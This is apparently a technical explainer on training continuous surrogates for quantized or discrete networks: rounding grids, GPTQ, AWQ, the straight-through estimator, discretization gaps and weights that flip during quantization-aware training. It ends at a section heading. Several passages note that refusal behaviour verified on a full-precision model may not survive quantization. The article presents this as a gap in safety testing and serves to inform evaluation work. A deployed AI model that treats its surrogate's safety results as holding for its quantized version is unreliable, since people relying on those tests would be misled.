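# Training and Testing a Continuous Surrogate for a Discrete or Quantized Model

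## How the model that is trained comes to differ from the model that is deployed

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to continuous numbers, but the networks people run are often limited to a short list of permitted values or to fixed choices. A developer may train a language model with 16 bits for each weight (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts) and then round every weight to one of 16 values so that the model fits on a laptop. Another may train a network whose units each blend several logical operations, then keep only one operation per unit. Both have trained a surrogate, the continuous or full-precision version of a model that someone trains or tests in place of the one users run. The discrete or rounded network that users run is the deployed model. Conversion saves memory and time and often seems to do little harm, but tests of the surrogate measure a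 different network from the deployed one.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, its file takes up 14.96 GiB, which is more than many laptops have free. People who run such models at home often use Ollama, a program that can download them from the public repository Hugging Face. According to the Hugging Face documentation, if the model's page has a 4-bit version labelled Q4_K_M, Ollama uses it by default, so users who don't choose a version get that one.

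Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured the effects of this quantization on the model. The file shrinks by 69.41%, to about 4.6 GiB, and generation speed on a server processor rises from 2.83 to 5.12 tokens (word fragments) per second. The model's score falls from 63.50 to 62.43 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 77.63 to 77.41 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kurt's five benchmarks did not include a test of refusal, and quantization changes nearly every weight in the large matrices. If a safety team has checked at 16 bits that the model refuses certain requests, these results do not show whether the version on a user's laptop still refuses them.

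### Rounding to a grid

Quantization means storing weights or activations as one of a small set of values. (Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a particular input.) Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, write the operation in a form that needs only three settings:

Q(w) = s · clip(round(w/s), n, p)

Here s is the step size, the distance between neighbouring values on the grid. Dividing by s expresses the weight in steps, and "round" picks the nearest whole number. "Clip" then pulls anything below n up to n and anything above p down to p, and multiplying by s returns the result to the original scale. Four bits can encode 16 whole numbers, commonly those from n = −8 to p = 7. With a step size of 0.10, three weights come out like this:

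| Original weight | w/s | After rounding | After clipping | Quantized weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.03 |
| −0.48 | −4.8 | −5 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| 0.93 | 9.3 | 9 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.23 |

The rounding error is the quantized weight minus the original. For a weight inside the grid, its magnitude is at most half a step. The weight of 0.93 lies beyond the end of the grid, so clipping gives it a much larger error.

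A wider step of s = 0.93/7, or about 0.133, would put the large weight exactly on the top value. But 0.17 would then round to 0.133 and −0.48 to −0.531, so both errors would grow, to −0.037 and −0.051. One large weight makes the grid coarser for the other weights, which is why practical formats divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own step size.

The number of bits also matters because it determines the step size, s. Engineers usually treat the rounding error inside the grid as uniformly distributed between −s/2 and s/2, which gives it a variance of s²/12. Over a given range, one more bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the variance to about a quarter. Going from 4 bits to 8 cuts it by a factor of around 250. In Kurt's tests, an 8-bit version of Llama scored 63.43 on MMLU, almost the same as the original's 63.50, but the file was only 46.87% smaller. The appeal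 of 4 bits is that it saves more memory. Google estimates that the 12-billion-parameter version of its open model Gemma 4 needs 26.7 GB to load at 16 bits, 13.4 GB at 8 and 6.7 GB at 4, so only the 4-bit version would load on a graphics card with 8 GB.

### The formats and methods in common use

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model without training it again on its task. Its simplest method, round-to-nearest, applies the formula above to every weight separately.

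*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It runs a small sample of text through the model and looks, layer by layer, for quantized weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared change in the layer's output, where W holds the original weights and X the layer's inputs. If rounding a weight from 0.17 up to 0.20 makes the output too high, GPTQ uses the correlations between inputs to choose which of the remaining weights to move, and cancels as much of the excess as it can. Quantizing a model with 175 billion parameters took about four GPU hours.

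AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that some weights matter much more than others. Rounding the language model OPT-6.7B to 3 bits with round-to-nearest raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54. Leaving the 1% of channels with the largest weights unrounded barely improved perplexity, to 22.37, but leaving the 1% that receive the largest activations unrounded lowered it to 11.39. Mixing precisions is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which keeps the product the same but shrinks the rounding error. For example, on a grid with step 0.10, the weight 0.17 rounds to 0.20, an error of +0.03. Doubled to 0.34, it rounds to 0.30, which counts as 0.15 once the input is halved, an error of −0.02. Doubling the important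 channels brought OPT-6.7B's perplexity to 11.92 with every weight rounded to 3 bits.

GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, the engine on which Ollama is based. Its older types, such as the 4-bit Q4_0 and the 8-bit Q8_0, store one scale for each block of 32 weights. The newer k-quants group weights into super-blocks of 256, split these into smaller groups, and store scales and often offsets for each group. The Llama file that Kurt made with Q4_K_M, a medium-size k-quant, averages about 4.9 bits per weight because it also stores the scales and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

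"4-bit" is a loose description of a quantized model. Kurt made three k-quants of Llama that all count as 3-bit, but they scored 68.31, 73.16 and 74.07 on GSM8K. The useful unit is the build, meaning one quantized copy of a model made with one method and one format. A GPTQ build also depends on the sample text used to make it, and Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ can fit that sample too closely. GPTQ and AWQ are both designed to keep each layer's output close to the original, but neither measures whether the model still answers correctly or still refuses the requests it used to refuse.

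### Why rounding and choosing give no gradient

If rounding does damage, the obvious remedy is to train with the rounding in place. This is difficult because training depends on gradients. In the forward pass, the network computes its output and a loss, which measures how wrong the output was. In the backward pass, the training software computes each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The software then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

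Rounding the weights leaves training without a useful gradient. On a grid with step 0.10, weights of 0.17 and 0.18 both round to 0.20, so they give the same output and the same loss, and the gradient is exactly zero. The same holds for every small change that does not cross a threshold. At the threshold of 0.15, the quantized weight jumps from 0.10 to 0.20 and the derivative does not exist. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the derivative as zero "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except at isolated points.

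Argmax, which picks the option with the highest score, has the same defect. If two options score 2.0 and 1.0, raising the lower score to 1.1 doesn't change the choice. The choice changes only at a tie, where it switches completely from one option to the other. Training that follows the true gradient through either operation would therefore leave the underlying weights or scores unchanged.

### Three places where a surrogate comes in

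Every practical way around this problem replaces the discrete step with something smooth. The methods differ in how much of the training uses the smooth version.

The smallest substitution changes only the backward pass. The straight-through estimator (STE) rounds when the network computes its output, but treats the rounding as the identity, or another smooth function, when it computes gradients. It is the standard tool of quantization-aware training (QAT), in which the forward pass already uses the rounded weights. QAT has to keep a second, continuous copy of each weight, called the latent weight, which it updates and then rounds again for each forward pass. Without that copy, rounding would erase small updates. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, and a latent weight starts at 0.17 and falls by 0.008 with each update. After two updates it is 0.154, and the network still uses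 0.20. The third update lowers it to 0.146, and the network switches to 0.10. After training, only the rounded weights are deployed.

Developers now use QAT on large language models, although Lin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it could not easily scale to them. In June 2026 Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced QAT versions of the whole Gemma 4 family in the Q4_0 format, with higher overall quality than PTQ gave. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a format for phones that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights and uses 8-bit activations. Kimi used QAT in the later stages of training K2 Thinking, with 4-bit weights in the model's expert components, and reports all its benchmark results at that precision, so the tested model is the same as the deployed one. Google also offers unquantized weights from its QAT pipeline for people who want to convert them to other formats, but anyone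 who tests those weights before converting them is again testing a surrogate.

A relaxation also changes the forward pass, replacing the discrete choice with a continuous mixture of the options during training. In a differentiable logic gate network, for example, each unit takes two inputs and has to become one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, such as AND or OR. During training, it computes all 16 and outputs a weighted average, with weights that sum to one. If a unit puts weight 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0, then AND gives 0, OR gives 1 and the unit outputs 0.4. The temperature sets how close the mixture is to a single option, and dividing it by ten would turn that 60/40 split into roughly 98/2. After training, argmax keeps only AND, so the unit outputs 0 for the same inputs. This discrete network is the one deployed, but it was never run during training,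 and its downstream units were trained with an input of 0.4 instead of 0.

The trained and deployed models differ most under post-training quantization (PTQ). The developer trains, and often evaluates, a full-precision model and quantizes it only afterwards, so training does nothing to prepare the weights for quantization. According to Nagel and colleagues, networks tolerate this well at 8 bits but lose accuracy at low bit widths, where quantization-aware training (QAT) has become the usual choice.

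### Splitting up the risk of a converted model

When a converted model performs badly, the conversion may be only part of the cause. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) separates three sources of poor performance. The analysis uses risk, the average task loss over the whole data distribution. It needs four values: the risk of the relaxed network that training produced, the lowest risk any relaxed network could reach, the lowest risk any discrete network could reach, and the risk of the network that argmax produces.

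The training gap is the trained relaxed risk minus the best relaxed risk, so it can't be negative. The relaxation gap is the best relaxed risk minus the best discrete risk. It can't be positive, because every discrete network is also a relaxed network with all the weight on one gate per unit. The discretization gap is the deployed risk minus the trained relaxed risk, and it can have either sign. The three gaps add up to the deployed risk minus the best discrete risk, because the relaxed terms cancel.

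Here are two invented networks, A and B, for the same task:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Best relaxed risk | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best discrete risk | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trained relaxed risk | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Deployed risk | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Training gap | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Relaxation gap | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Discretization gap | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Excess risk of the deployed network | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Network A loses 0.07 on conversion, but it ends up within 0.02 of 0.25, which no discrete network can get below. Network B loses nothing on conversion because it trained so badly that conversion could hardly make it worse. Someone who compared only the discretization gaps would pick B, even though it is the worse network to deploy. Good relaxed training is no guarantee either, since Gerlach proves that argmax can miss the best discrete network even when the relaxed one is optimal and every unit assigns nearly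 all its probability to one gate.

The same accounting works for rounded weights, since every value on the grid is also a permitted full-precision value. Llama's loss of 1.07 points on MMLU is the counterpart of a discretization gap, and it is easy to measure by comparing scores before and after rounding. But that comparison can't show how much of the loss a better procedure would have avoided, because nobody knows how well the best possible 4-bit Llama would score. The first question for anyone who trains with a surrogate is therefore whether the training procedure reaches a good discrete model.

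Because risk is an average over a task, it can stay the same after conversion even if the model's behavior changes on the few prompts that a safety test covered. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) covers 51 combinations of model and quantization setting and compares 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. A good benchmark score after conversion therefore can't replace a safety test, and a property tested on the surrogate may not hold in the deployed model.

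## Getting a gradient through rounding: the straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator (STE) gets around the zero gradient by measuring the gradient at the rounded weights and applying it to the latent ones. Each update in quantization-aware training (QAT) has four steps:

1. Round the latent weights w to the grid, which gives the quantized weights Q(w).
2. Run the forward pass with Q(w) and compute the loss.
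3. Compute the gradient of the loss at Q(w), as if the quantized weights were ordinary continuous ones.
4. Multiply that gradient by the learning rate η, a small number that sets how far each update moves, and subtract the result from the latent weights.

With f for the loss, the whole rule is:

w_new = w − η · ∇f(Q(w))

In the earlier example, a gradient of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01 would lower the latent weight by 0.008 per update. The 0.8 is the slope of the loss at the rounded value, 0.20, so it would be the same for any latent weight that rounds to 0.20, such as 0.151 or 0.249. Once the rounded value switches to 0.10, the gradient is the slope of the loss at 0.10.

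By the chain rule, the gradient for a latent weight is the slope of the loss with respect to the quantized weight, times the slope of the rounding function. The second factor is zero, but the STE replaces it with 1. Nagel and colleagues give the version most QAT work uses, which uses 1 for latent weights within the grid's range and 0 for those outside it. If the grid ends at 0.70, a latent weight of 0.93 gets no gradient from the task loss.

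*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the straight-through estimator to the perceptron, a single-layer classifier from the 1950s that used the slope of the identity in place of the slope of its on/off output. Geoffrey Hinton extended this to networks with several layers in a 2012 online course. The name comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), which studies neurons that switch on at random with a probability that depends on their input. One of its four approaches, presented as a heuristic, copies the gradient at the neuron's output back to its input.

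### What "bias" means when the true gradient is zero

People often call the STE biased, meaning that its average differs from the quantity it estimates. This definition works well for random neurons, because slightly raising a neuron's probability of switching on slightly changes the average loss, so there is a true, nonzero gradient to estimate. Bengio and colleagues describe an unbiased estimator of that gradient.

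The gradient of deterministic rounding is zero almost everywhere, so an unbiased estimate of it would average zero, and the weights would drift randomly or stay put. By this definition, every useful update rule is biased. Nagel and colleagues call the idea that the STE gives biased gradients in deterministic training "opaque". *StableQAT* (2026) disagrees and attributes "biased and unstable gradient updates", especially at very low bit widths, to the mismatch between rounding and the identity.

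The criticism makes sense only in comparison with another gradient. One option is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the quantized model's average loss when small random noise is added to the latent weights. For the latent weight of 0.17 on a grid with step 0.10, suppose the noise is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. The sum rounds to 0.20 in 70% of cases and to 0.10 in 30%, which averages to 0.17. With this noise, the average rounded value equals the latent weight for any weight, so its slope is 1, the value the STE uses. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) derives the matching noise for several other versions of the STE.

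But the average loss is not the loss at the average weight. Suppose the loss is ½(ŵ − 0.17)², where ŵ is the quantized weight, so that 0.20 is the better of the two grid values. The loss is 0.00045 at 0.20 and 0.00245 at 0.10. The smoothed loss therefore has a slope of (0.00045 − 0.00245)/0.10 = −0.02 at 0.17, and following it would raise the latent weight, which keeps the network at 0.20. The STE gradient is 0.20 − 0.17 = +0.03, which lowers the latent weight towards the threshold at 0.15. Against the smoothed loss, the STE has the wrong sign here. (It is also how weights come to flip back and forth between grid values, the subject of the next section.)

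### When the update lowers the loss

The straight-through gradient can also be compared with the gradient of the loss averaged over all possible inputs. If only the activations are quantized, this average is smooth, because a slight change to a weight flips a unit's output for only a small share of the inputs. The loss on any single input still jumps.

Yin and colleagues used this to ask which backward functions work. Their network has two trainable layers with on/off activations in between. The inputs are Gaussian, the data are unlimited, and a network of the same form produces the correct answers. They compared three backward functions:

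- the identity, with slope 1 everywhere;
- the ReLU, with slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones;
- the clipped ReLU, with slope 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere.

With either kind of ReLU, the expected STE update points downhill on the average loss. If the learning rate is small enough and the first-layer weights stay away from zero, the loss falls at every update and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point (a flat point that is not a minimum). But with the identity, the STE gradient does not vanish near certain local minima, so training can't converge to them.

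The minima in that proof are bad ones, where the first-layer weights point in exactly the wrong direction, so leaving them might be an improvement. The experiments are more worrying. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training with the identity or the plain ReLU could start at a good minimum and end at one with a much higher training loss. The clipped ReLU did best on the deeper networks. Nagel and colleagues' rule applies the same idea to weights, passing no gradient to those outside the grid.

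The identity does have guarantees in a narrower setting. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) fixes the output layer, trains only the first layer from all-zero weights, and uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a set amount. Every unit's weights then remain a multiple of one shared vector u, and the network's prediction is the sign of u·x for an input x. If the network is wide enough, an example with label y (+1 or −1) changes u only when u·x has the wrong sign or is zero, and the change is η·y·x. This is the perceptron update again, and it is also exact subgradient descent (gradient descent for functions with corners) on max(−y·u·x, 0). In this setting, the STE update therefore minimises a convex loss that is easy to minimise, although it is not a gradient of the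 network's own loss.

Ying uses this to bound how much the trained weights change when one training example is replaced, and from that, how well the trained model generalizes to new data. After n² updates on n examples, the expected excess of the convex loss on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a gap γ separates the two classes and no input is longer than R, a classifier picked at random from those produced during one pass through the data has an expected error rate of at most R²/(γ²n). With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1%. Unlike Yin and colleagues, Ying does not assume Gaussian inputs. However, the results cover only networks that separate the classes with a straight line, so it is hard to conclude much from them about language models.

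Neither proof covers quantized weights. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) analyzes them for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, which can also be quantized. As the number of weights grows, the randomness of single updates averages out, and a pair of differential equations predicts the error. The error stays on a plateau, drops sharply, and then levels off at a floor that is lower with more bits. Someone watching the early plateau of a low-bit run could easily conclude that training has failed.

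In simulations with 3-bit weights, a grid that ran only from −0.25 to 0.25 slowed training and left a higher final error than wider grids did. Quantizing the inputs to 3 bits made the error rise and fall before it settled. For very small learning rates, weight quantization adds an error proportional to s²·p(1 − p), where s is the spacing between grid values and p is the ideal weight's position between two neighbouring values, as a fraction of that spacing. At p = 0.3 this is 0.21s², compared with 0.09s² for rounding the ideal weight to the nearer value. In this model, the STE ends up somewhat worse than the best discrete solution because its weights keep switching between the two neighbours.

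*QUASAR* (2026) derives a related bound on the final loss for QAT more generally. The bound includes a term for the quantizer's reconstruction error, weighted by its effect on the loss. Both results suggest that the choice of grid deserves as much attention as the choice of backward function.

### Most custom estimators for weights are the STE again

Researchers have put a lot of work into improving the backward function. They usually object that a straight line approximates a staircase poorly, and replace it with a smooth curve that has steps in it. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) describe 15 such proposals in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* and prove that, for weights, a large class of them trains in almost the same way as the plain STE.

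While a latent weight stays between two rounding thresholds, the network uses the same quantized weight whatever the backward function is. The backward function only changes how fast the latent weight crosses the interval. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.15 and 0.25, and the backward function has slope 0.5 in the lower half of the interval and 2 in the upper half. A latent weight moving down from 0.20 then moves at half the speed it would have with slope 1, so it takes as long to reach 0.15 as it would take to cover 0.10 with slope 1.

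The plain STE can reproduce this timing with a different learning rate and starting weight. Crossing the whole interval takes 0.05/0.5 + 0.05/2 = 0.125 in the same units, compared with 0.10 for the plain STE, so its learning rate has to be multiplied by 0.10/0.125 = 0.8. Its starting weight has to move from 0.20 to 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.23. The weight is then 0.08 from the threshold and takes 0.08/0.8 = 0.10 to reach it, as before. Both networks switch to 0.10 at the same moment, so they get the same gradients afterwards.

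The theorem requires the slope to vary smoothly, stay above zero and repeat in every interval, and the match is close only for small learning rates. Schoenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that the slope doesn't always stay above zero in many published estimators, but they argue that the conclusion still holds. With Adam, a common optimizer that scales each update by the size of recent gradients, even the adjustments to the learning rate and starting weights are unnecessary.

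The experiments compared the plain STE with a popular tanh-shaped estimator, using 2-bit weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the adjustments in place, 98.31% of the quantized weights were identical after training with ordinary gradient descent. Keeping the same estimator but raising the learning rate by 1% gave 98.66%. On the image classifier ResNet50, agreement was only 68.94%, compared with 75.64% for the learning-rate change, and skipping the adjustment reduced it only to 67.53%. This is weaker support for the theory, although small differences tend to grow in large networks. The accuracies were close, but the plain STE did better on validation data, with 69.83% against 68.77% under gradient descent and 70.01% against 69.37% under Adam.

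This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that the backward function matters a great deal, because they studied activations. The timing argument depends on a latent value that persists from one update to the next, which activations lack. For weights, researchers should probably compare any new backward function that has a reported gain with a plain STE with a well-tuned learning rate before adopting it.

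### Why a gradient from the rounded weights can help

In *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, Li, Ma and Cui (2026) argue that the mismatch between the forward and backward pass, which has so far looked like a defect, is the reason QAT can rescue models that post-training quantization (PTQ) ruins.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how. Let a weight y have the loss 5·max(|y| − 0.7, 0)², which is zero between −0.7 and 0.7 and rises steeply outside. The grid is the whole numbers, and full-precision training has left y at 0.6, where the loss and gradient are both zero, so more full-precision training would never move it. But 0.6 rounds to 1, where the loss is 5 × 0.3² = 0.45 and the gradient is 10 × 0.3 = 3. One STE update with a learning rate of 0.05 moves y to 0.6 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.45, which rounds to 0, so the deployed loss is zero.

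Li and colleagues believe that the loss of a real network has a similar shape in many dimensions. They describe a low-loss "river" along which full-precision training travels, a nearly flat basin on either side of it, and steep valley walls beyond. PTQ fails when the grid is so coarse that rounding carries the weights out of the basin and up a wall. Methods in the style of GPTQ estimate the damage from the curvature of the loss around the original weights, and inside a flat basin there is hardly any curvature to warn of the wall. In the example it is zero at 0.6, so by that measure 0 and 1 are equally good choices. Li and colleagues also construct a two-dimensional case in which the curvature rule picks a grid point outside the basin even though a good one lies nearby, and the steeper the wall, the worse the mistake. (Their rule is a simplification of what GPTQ does.)

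They prove that the STE brings the rounded weights back into the basin in a finite number of updates if the learning rate is small and the basin is wide enough. A coarser grid raises the bound on the number of updates, and beyond some coarseness the guarantee no longer holds. The basin has to extend more than twice the largest rounding error from its centre. The example above doesn't meet this condition, since 0.7 is less than 2 × 0.5, but the STE still recovers there, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

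A sceptic could reply that QAT helps only because it is extra training. To test this, Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 180 epochs (passes through the data) and then split the runs. One branch did 20 epochs of QAT. The other did 20 more epochs at full precision and then applied AdaRound, a PTQ method that learns whether to round each weight up or down. These are the average accuracies over five random seeds, in percent:

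| Network | Bits | QAT | Full precision, then AdaRound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 87.92 | 84.51 |
| ResNet-20 | 3 | 91.19 | 91.08 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 91.75 | 91.87 |
| ResNet-56 | 2 | 90.50 | 89.07 |
| ResNet-56 | 3 | 92.80 | 93.04 |
| ResNet-56 | 4 | 93.42 | 93.46 |

QAT is clearly better at 2 bits. At 3 and 4 bits the results differ by at most a quarter of a point, and the full-precision branch is usually ahead. This fits the theory, since rounding to a fine enough grid keeps the weights in the basin. With the 2-bit ResNet-20, applying AdaRound at epoch 180 gave more than 86% accuracy, so the additional full-precision training made the quantized model worse.

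The benefit ends at different points for different models. On DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer with 5 million weights, QAT at 3 bits reached 66.60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The equal-budget branch, this time with GPTQ, reached 56.73%, though from a single seed. The unquantized model scored 72.14%.

In a synthetic matrix problem with 500 parameters, rounding left a loss of 0.7502, and QAT reduced it to 0.2543. The QAT solution was farther from the original weights than the rounded one (0.594 against 0.474) and lay in an almost perpendicular direction. So QAT does more than round carefully, and the quantized model nearest the original weights isn't necessarily the best one. In a Llama-style language model with 213 million weights, the angle between the GPTQ and QAT directions was similar, at about 92°, but this was one run with one 4-bit format.

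The basin account seems the best available explanation of why PTQ fails suddenly at low bit widths. It is still a local account, and Li and colleagues checked it by plotting the loss along only a few of millions of directions. Their analysis leaves out quantized activations and learned step sizes, both common in practice.

### Correcting the STE with measured losses

If the STE sometimes points the wrong way, one remedy is to check its direction against measured changes in the loss. Zeroth-order methods use such measurements to estimate the slope without a backward pass. They move the weights a small step each way along a random direction, measure the loss at both points, and estimate the slope from the difference. This works for a quantized model because the steps can carry weights across rounding thresholds. But in a model with millions of weights, each random direction gives very little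 information about the full gradient, so a good estimate takes a huge number of measurements.

Yang and Aamodt's method, FOGZO, saves most of them by measuring along the STE's own direction, with a little random noise mixed in. If v is that mixed direction, ε the size of the nudge and L̂ the loss of the quantized model, the corrected gradient is:

G = v · [L̂(w + εv) − L̂(w − εv)] / 2ε

If the loss doesn't change along v, the correction makes the update zero, and if the STE points uphill, the correction reverses the update. In the earlier example with a latent weight of 0.17, the recommended nudge is about 0.029, so the loss is measured at 0.199 and 0.141, which round to 0.20 and 0.10. The loss is lower at 0.20, so the corrected update raises the latent weight, whereas the plain STE would have lowered it.

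Each FOGZO update requires two additional forward passes. On a tiny network for MNIST, FOGZO needed 796 times less computation than a purely zeroth-order method to reach the same loss.

FOGZO's gains over the plain STE depend heavily on how good the rest of the setup is. With 2-bit weights and one fixed step size for all layers, FOGZO raised the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 62.72% to 70.06%. When each layer learned its own step size, the plain STE reached 72.76% and FOGZO added only 0.16 points, well within the variation between runs. On the full ImageNet, ResNet-18 with learned step sizes scored slightly lower with FOGZO (66.13%) than with the plain STE (66.51%). For the largest language model Yang and Aamodt trained, with 300 million parameters and 2-bit weights and activations, FOGZO lowered perplexity from 22.90 to 22.72.

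FOGZO is slower than the plain STE, so the fairest test gives both the same training time, which lets the STE train on more text. Yang and Aamodt did this with a small Llama-style model, using FOGZO only for the last part of training. Perplexity was 38.67 with FOGZO in the last 10% of training, against 38.69 for the STE, and 37.93 with FOGZO in the last 30%, against 38.25. The gain is real but modest, and FOGZO requires latent weights stored at 32 bits, because 16-bit storage loses the tiny nudges to them.

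*Q-MINO* (Li, 2026) instead derives the correction from past gradients, combining those from recent updates into one steadier direction. The method is mainly for very low bit widths, where noisy STE updates can leave weights oscillating between neighbouring grid values.

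## Weights that keep flipping: instability in quantization-aware training

During quantization-aware training (QAT), some weights keep switching between two neighbouring grid values until training stops, and the deployed model gets whichever value each weight had at the last update. The straight-through estimator (STE) causes this switching, as an example with a single weight can show.

### One weight in a loop

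Suppose the grid is the whole numbers, the ideal value of the weight is 0.7, and the loss is ½(ŵ − 0.7)², where ŵ is the rounded weight. The STE gradient is then ŵ − 0.7. A latent weight below 0.5 rounds to 0, so the gradient is −0.7 and the update raises the weight by 0.7 times the learning rate. A latent weight of 0.5 or above rounds to 1, so the gradient is 0.3 and the update lowers the weight by 0.3 times the learning rate. Both updates push the weight towards the threshold at 0.5, and neither is zero because 0.7 is not on the grid.

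With a learning rate of 0.01 and a start at 0.500, ten updates look like this:

| Latent weight | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.505 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.503 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded weight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The next update brings the latent weight back to 0.500 and the loop starts again. If p is the share of updates in which the weight rounds to 1, the latent weight's falls and rises balance when 0.3p = 0.7(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. The rounded weight therefore averages 0.7, the ideal value, but the network only ever uses 0 or 1. Its loss averages 0.105, compared with 0.045 if the weight stayed at 1.

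A smaller learning rate doesn't stop the flipping. At 0.001, the latent weight moves from 0.5000 to 0.4997 to 0.5004. The swings are ten times smaller, but the rounded weight follows the same sequence of ones and zeros, and each flip is still a full step. Nagel and colleagues analyzed this kind of example and found that how often the weight flips depends only on the distance from the ideal value to the nearest grid value, as a fraction of the step size. A weight with an ideal value of 0.95 would visit 0 once in 20 updates, whatever the learning rate. Most training schedules lower the learning rate almost to zero at the end, so the latent weights can look as if they have converged while the rounded ones are still flipping.

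Replacing the STE's constant slope with another positive slope doesn't stop the flipping either, because that changes the strength of the two pushes but not their direction. Nagel and colleagues tried two such estimators on their example, and the weight kept flipping with both.

### What flipping did to MobileNetV2

In the classic demonstration, Nagel and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, an image classifier small enough for phones, on ImageNet with 3-bit weights. About 5% of the weights were still flipping when training ended. Accuracy averaged 64.97% over three runs, compared with 71.7% at full precision.

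Most of this loss came from batch normalization. A batch-normalization layer rescales activations using their mean and variance. During training it keeps running averages of both, and the deployed network uses those averages. When weights flip, a layer's outputs jump from one update to the next, so the running averages mix the statistics of many slightly different networks and may poorly match those of the final one. The problem is worse in MobileNetV2 than in most networks because some of its layers compute each output from only a few weights, so a single flip changes the output a lot.

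Nagel and colleagues repaired the batch-normalization statistics by running a small sample of data through the finished network and computing them again, without changing any weights. Accuracy rose to 69.50%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 1.23 points to 0.04. At 4 bits the same step raised accuracy from 68.99% to 71.01%, and at 8 bits it added only 0.1 points. It hardly changed ResNet18, where each output sums over many more weights and the flips average out. For any low-bit network trained with batch normalization, this step is worth trying before anything more complicated. Language models normally use layers that compute their statistics afresh for each input, so they don't have this particular problem.

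To find out whether flipping also harms the weights themselves, Nagel and colleagues changed only the flipping weights in the trained network. First they chose each one's value at random from its two grid values, with probabilities proportional to the time it had spent at each. Then they used a version of AdaRound to choose all the values together to minimise the training loss.

| Flipping weights | Training loss | Accuracy (%) |
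|---|---|---|
| As training left them | 1.3566 | 69.50 |
| Random draw, average | 1.3547 | 69.58 |
| Random draw, best | 1.3391 | 69.85 |
| Chosen with AdaRound | 1.3070 | 70.12 |
| Frozen during training | not reported | 70.33 |

The trained network was no better than the average network whose flipping weights were drawn at random. The last stretch of training had in effect chosen the values of these weights at random, with unequal odds, although a much better combination, scoring 70.12%, was available. Freezing the weights during training raised the score to 70.33%, which suggests that the flips had also been pushing other weights in poor directions. That difference is small, though, so the evidence for an effect on other weights is weaker than the evidence that the final values were effectively random.

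### How to detect it

Nagel and colleagues count a flip when a weight's rounded value changes in the opposite direction to its previous change, and they keep a running average of the count. Requiring a reversal excludes weights that are moving steadily across the grid. In the example above, six of every ten updates are flips.

A second measure, from *TetraJet-v2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), divides the total distance the rounded weight has moved by the total distance the latent weight has moved. Over the ten updates above, the latent weight moves a total of 0.042 and the rounded weight moves 6, a ratio of about 143. For a weight that crosses the grid steadily, the ratio is close to 1. Tracking this ratio for every weight takes a lot of memory, so for larger models *TetraJet-v2* tracks only the 5% of weights nearest to a threshold.

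Both measures have to run during training. With only a finished checkpoint, the best evidence is a histogram of the latent weights' distances from their nearest grid values, measured in steps. Weights that keep flipping cluster at the thresholds, half a step from the nearest grid value. Making the histogram requires the latent weights, which developers usually don't release with the deployed model.

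*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause of flipping, in formats that give each block of weights its own scale. When a very large weight shifts the scale, other weights in the block can round to different values even though they have barely moved and are not near a threshold. The distance ratio also detects these flips, but a single histogram may not.

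### Dampening and freezing

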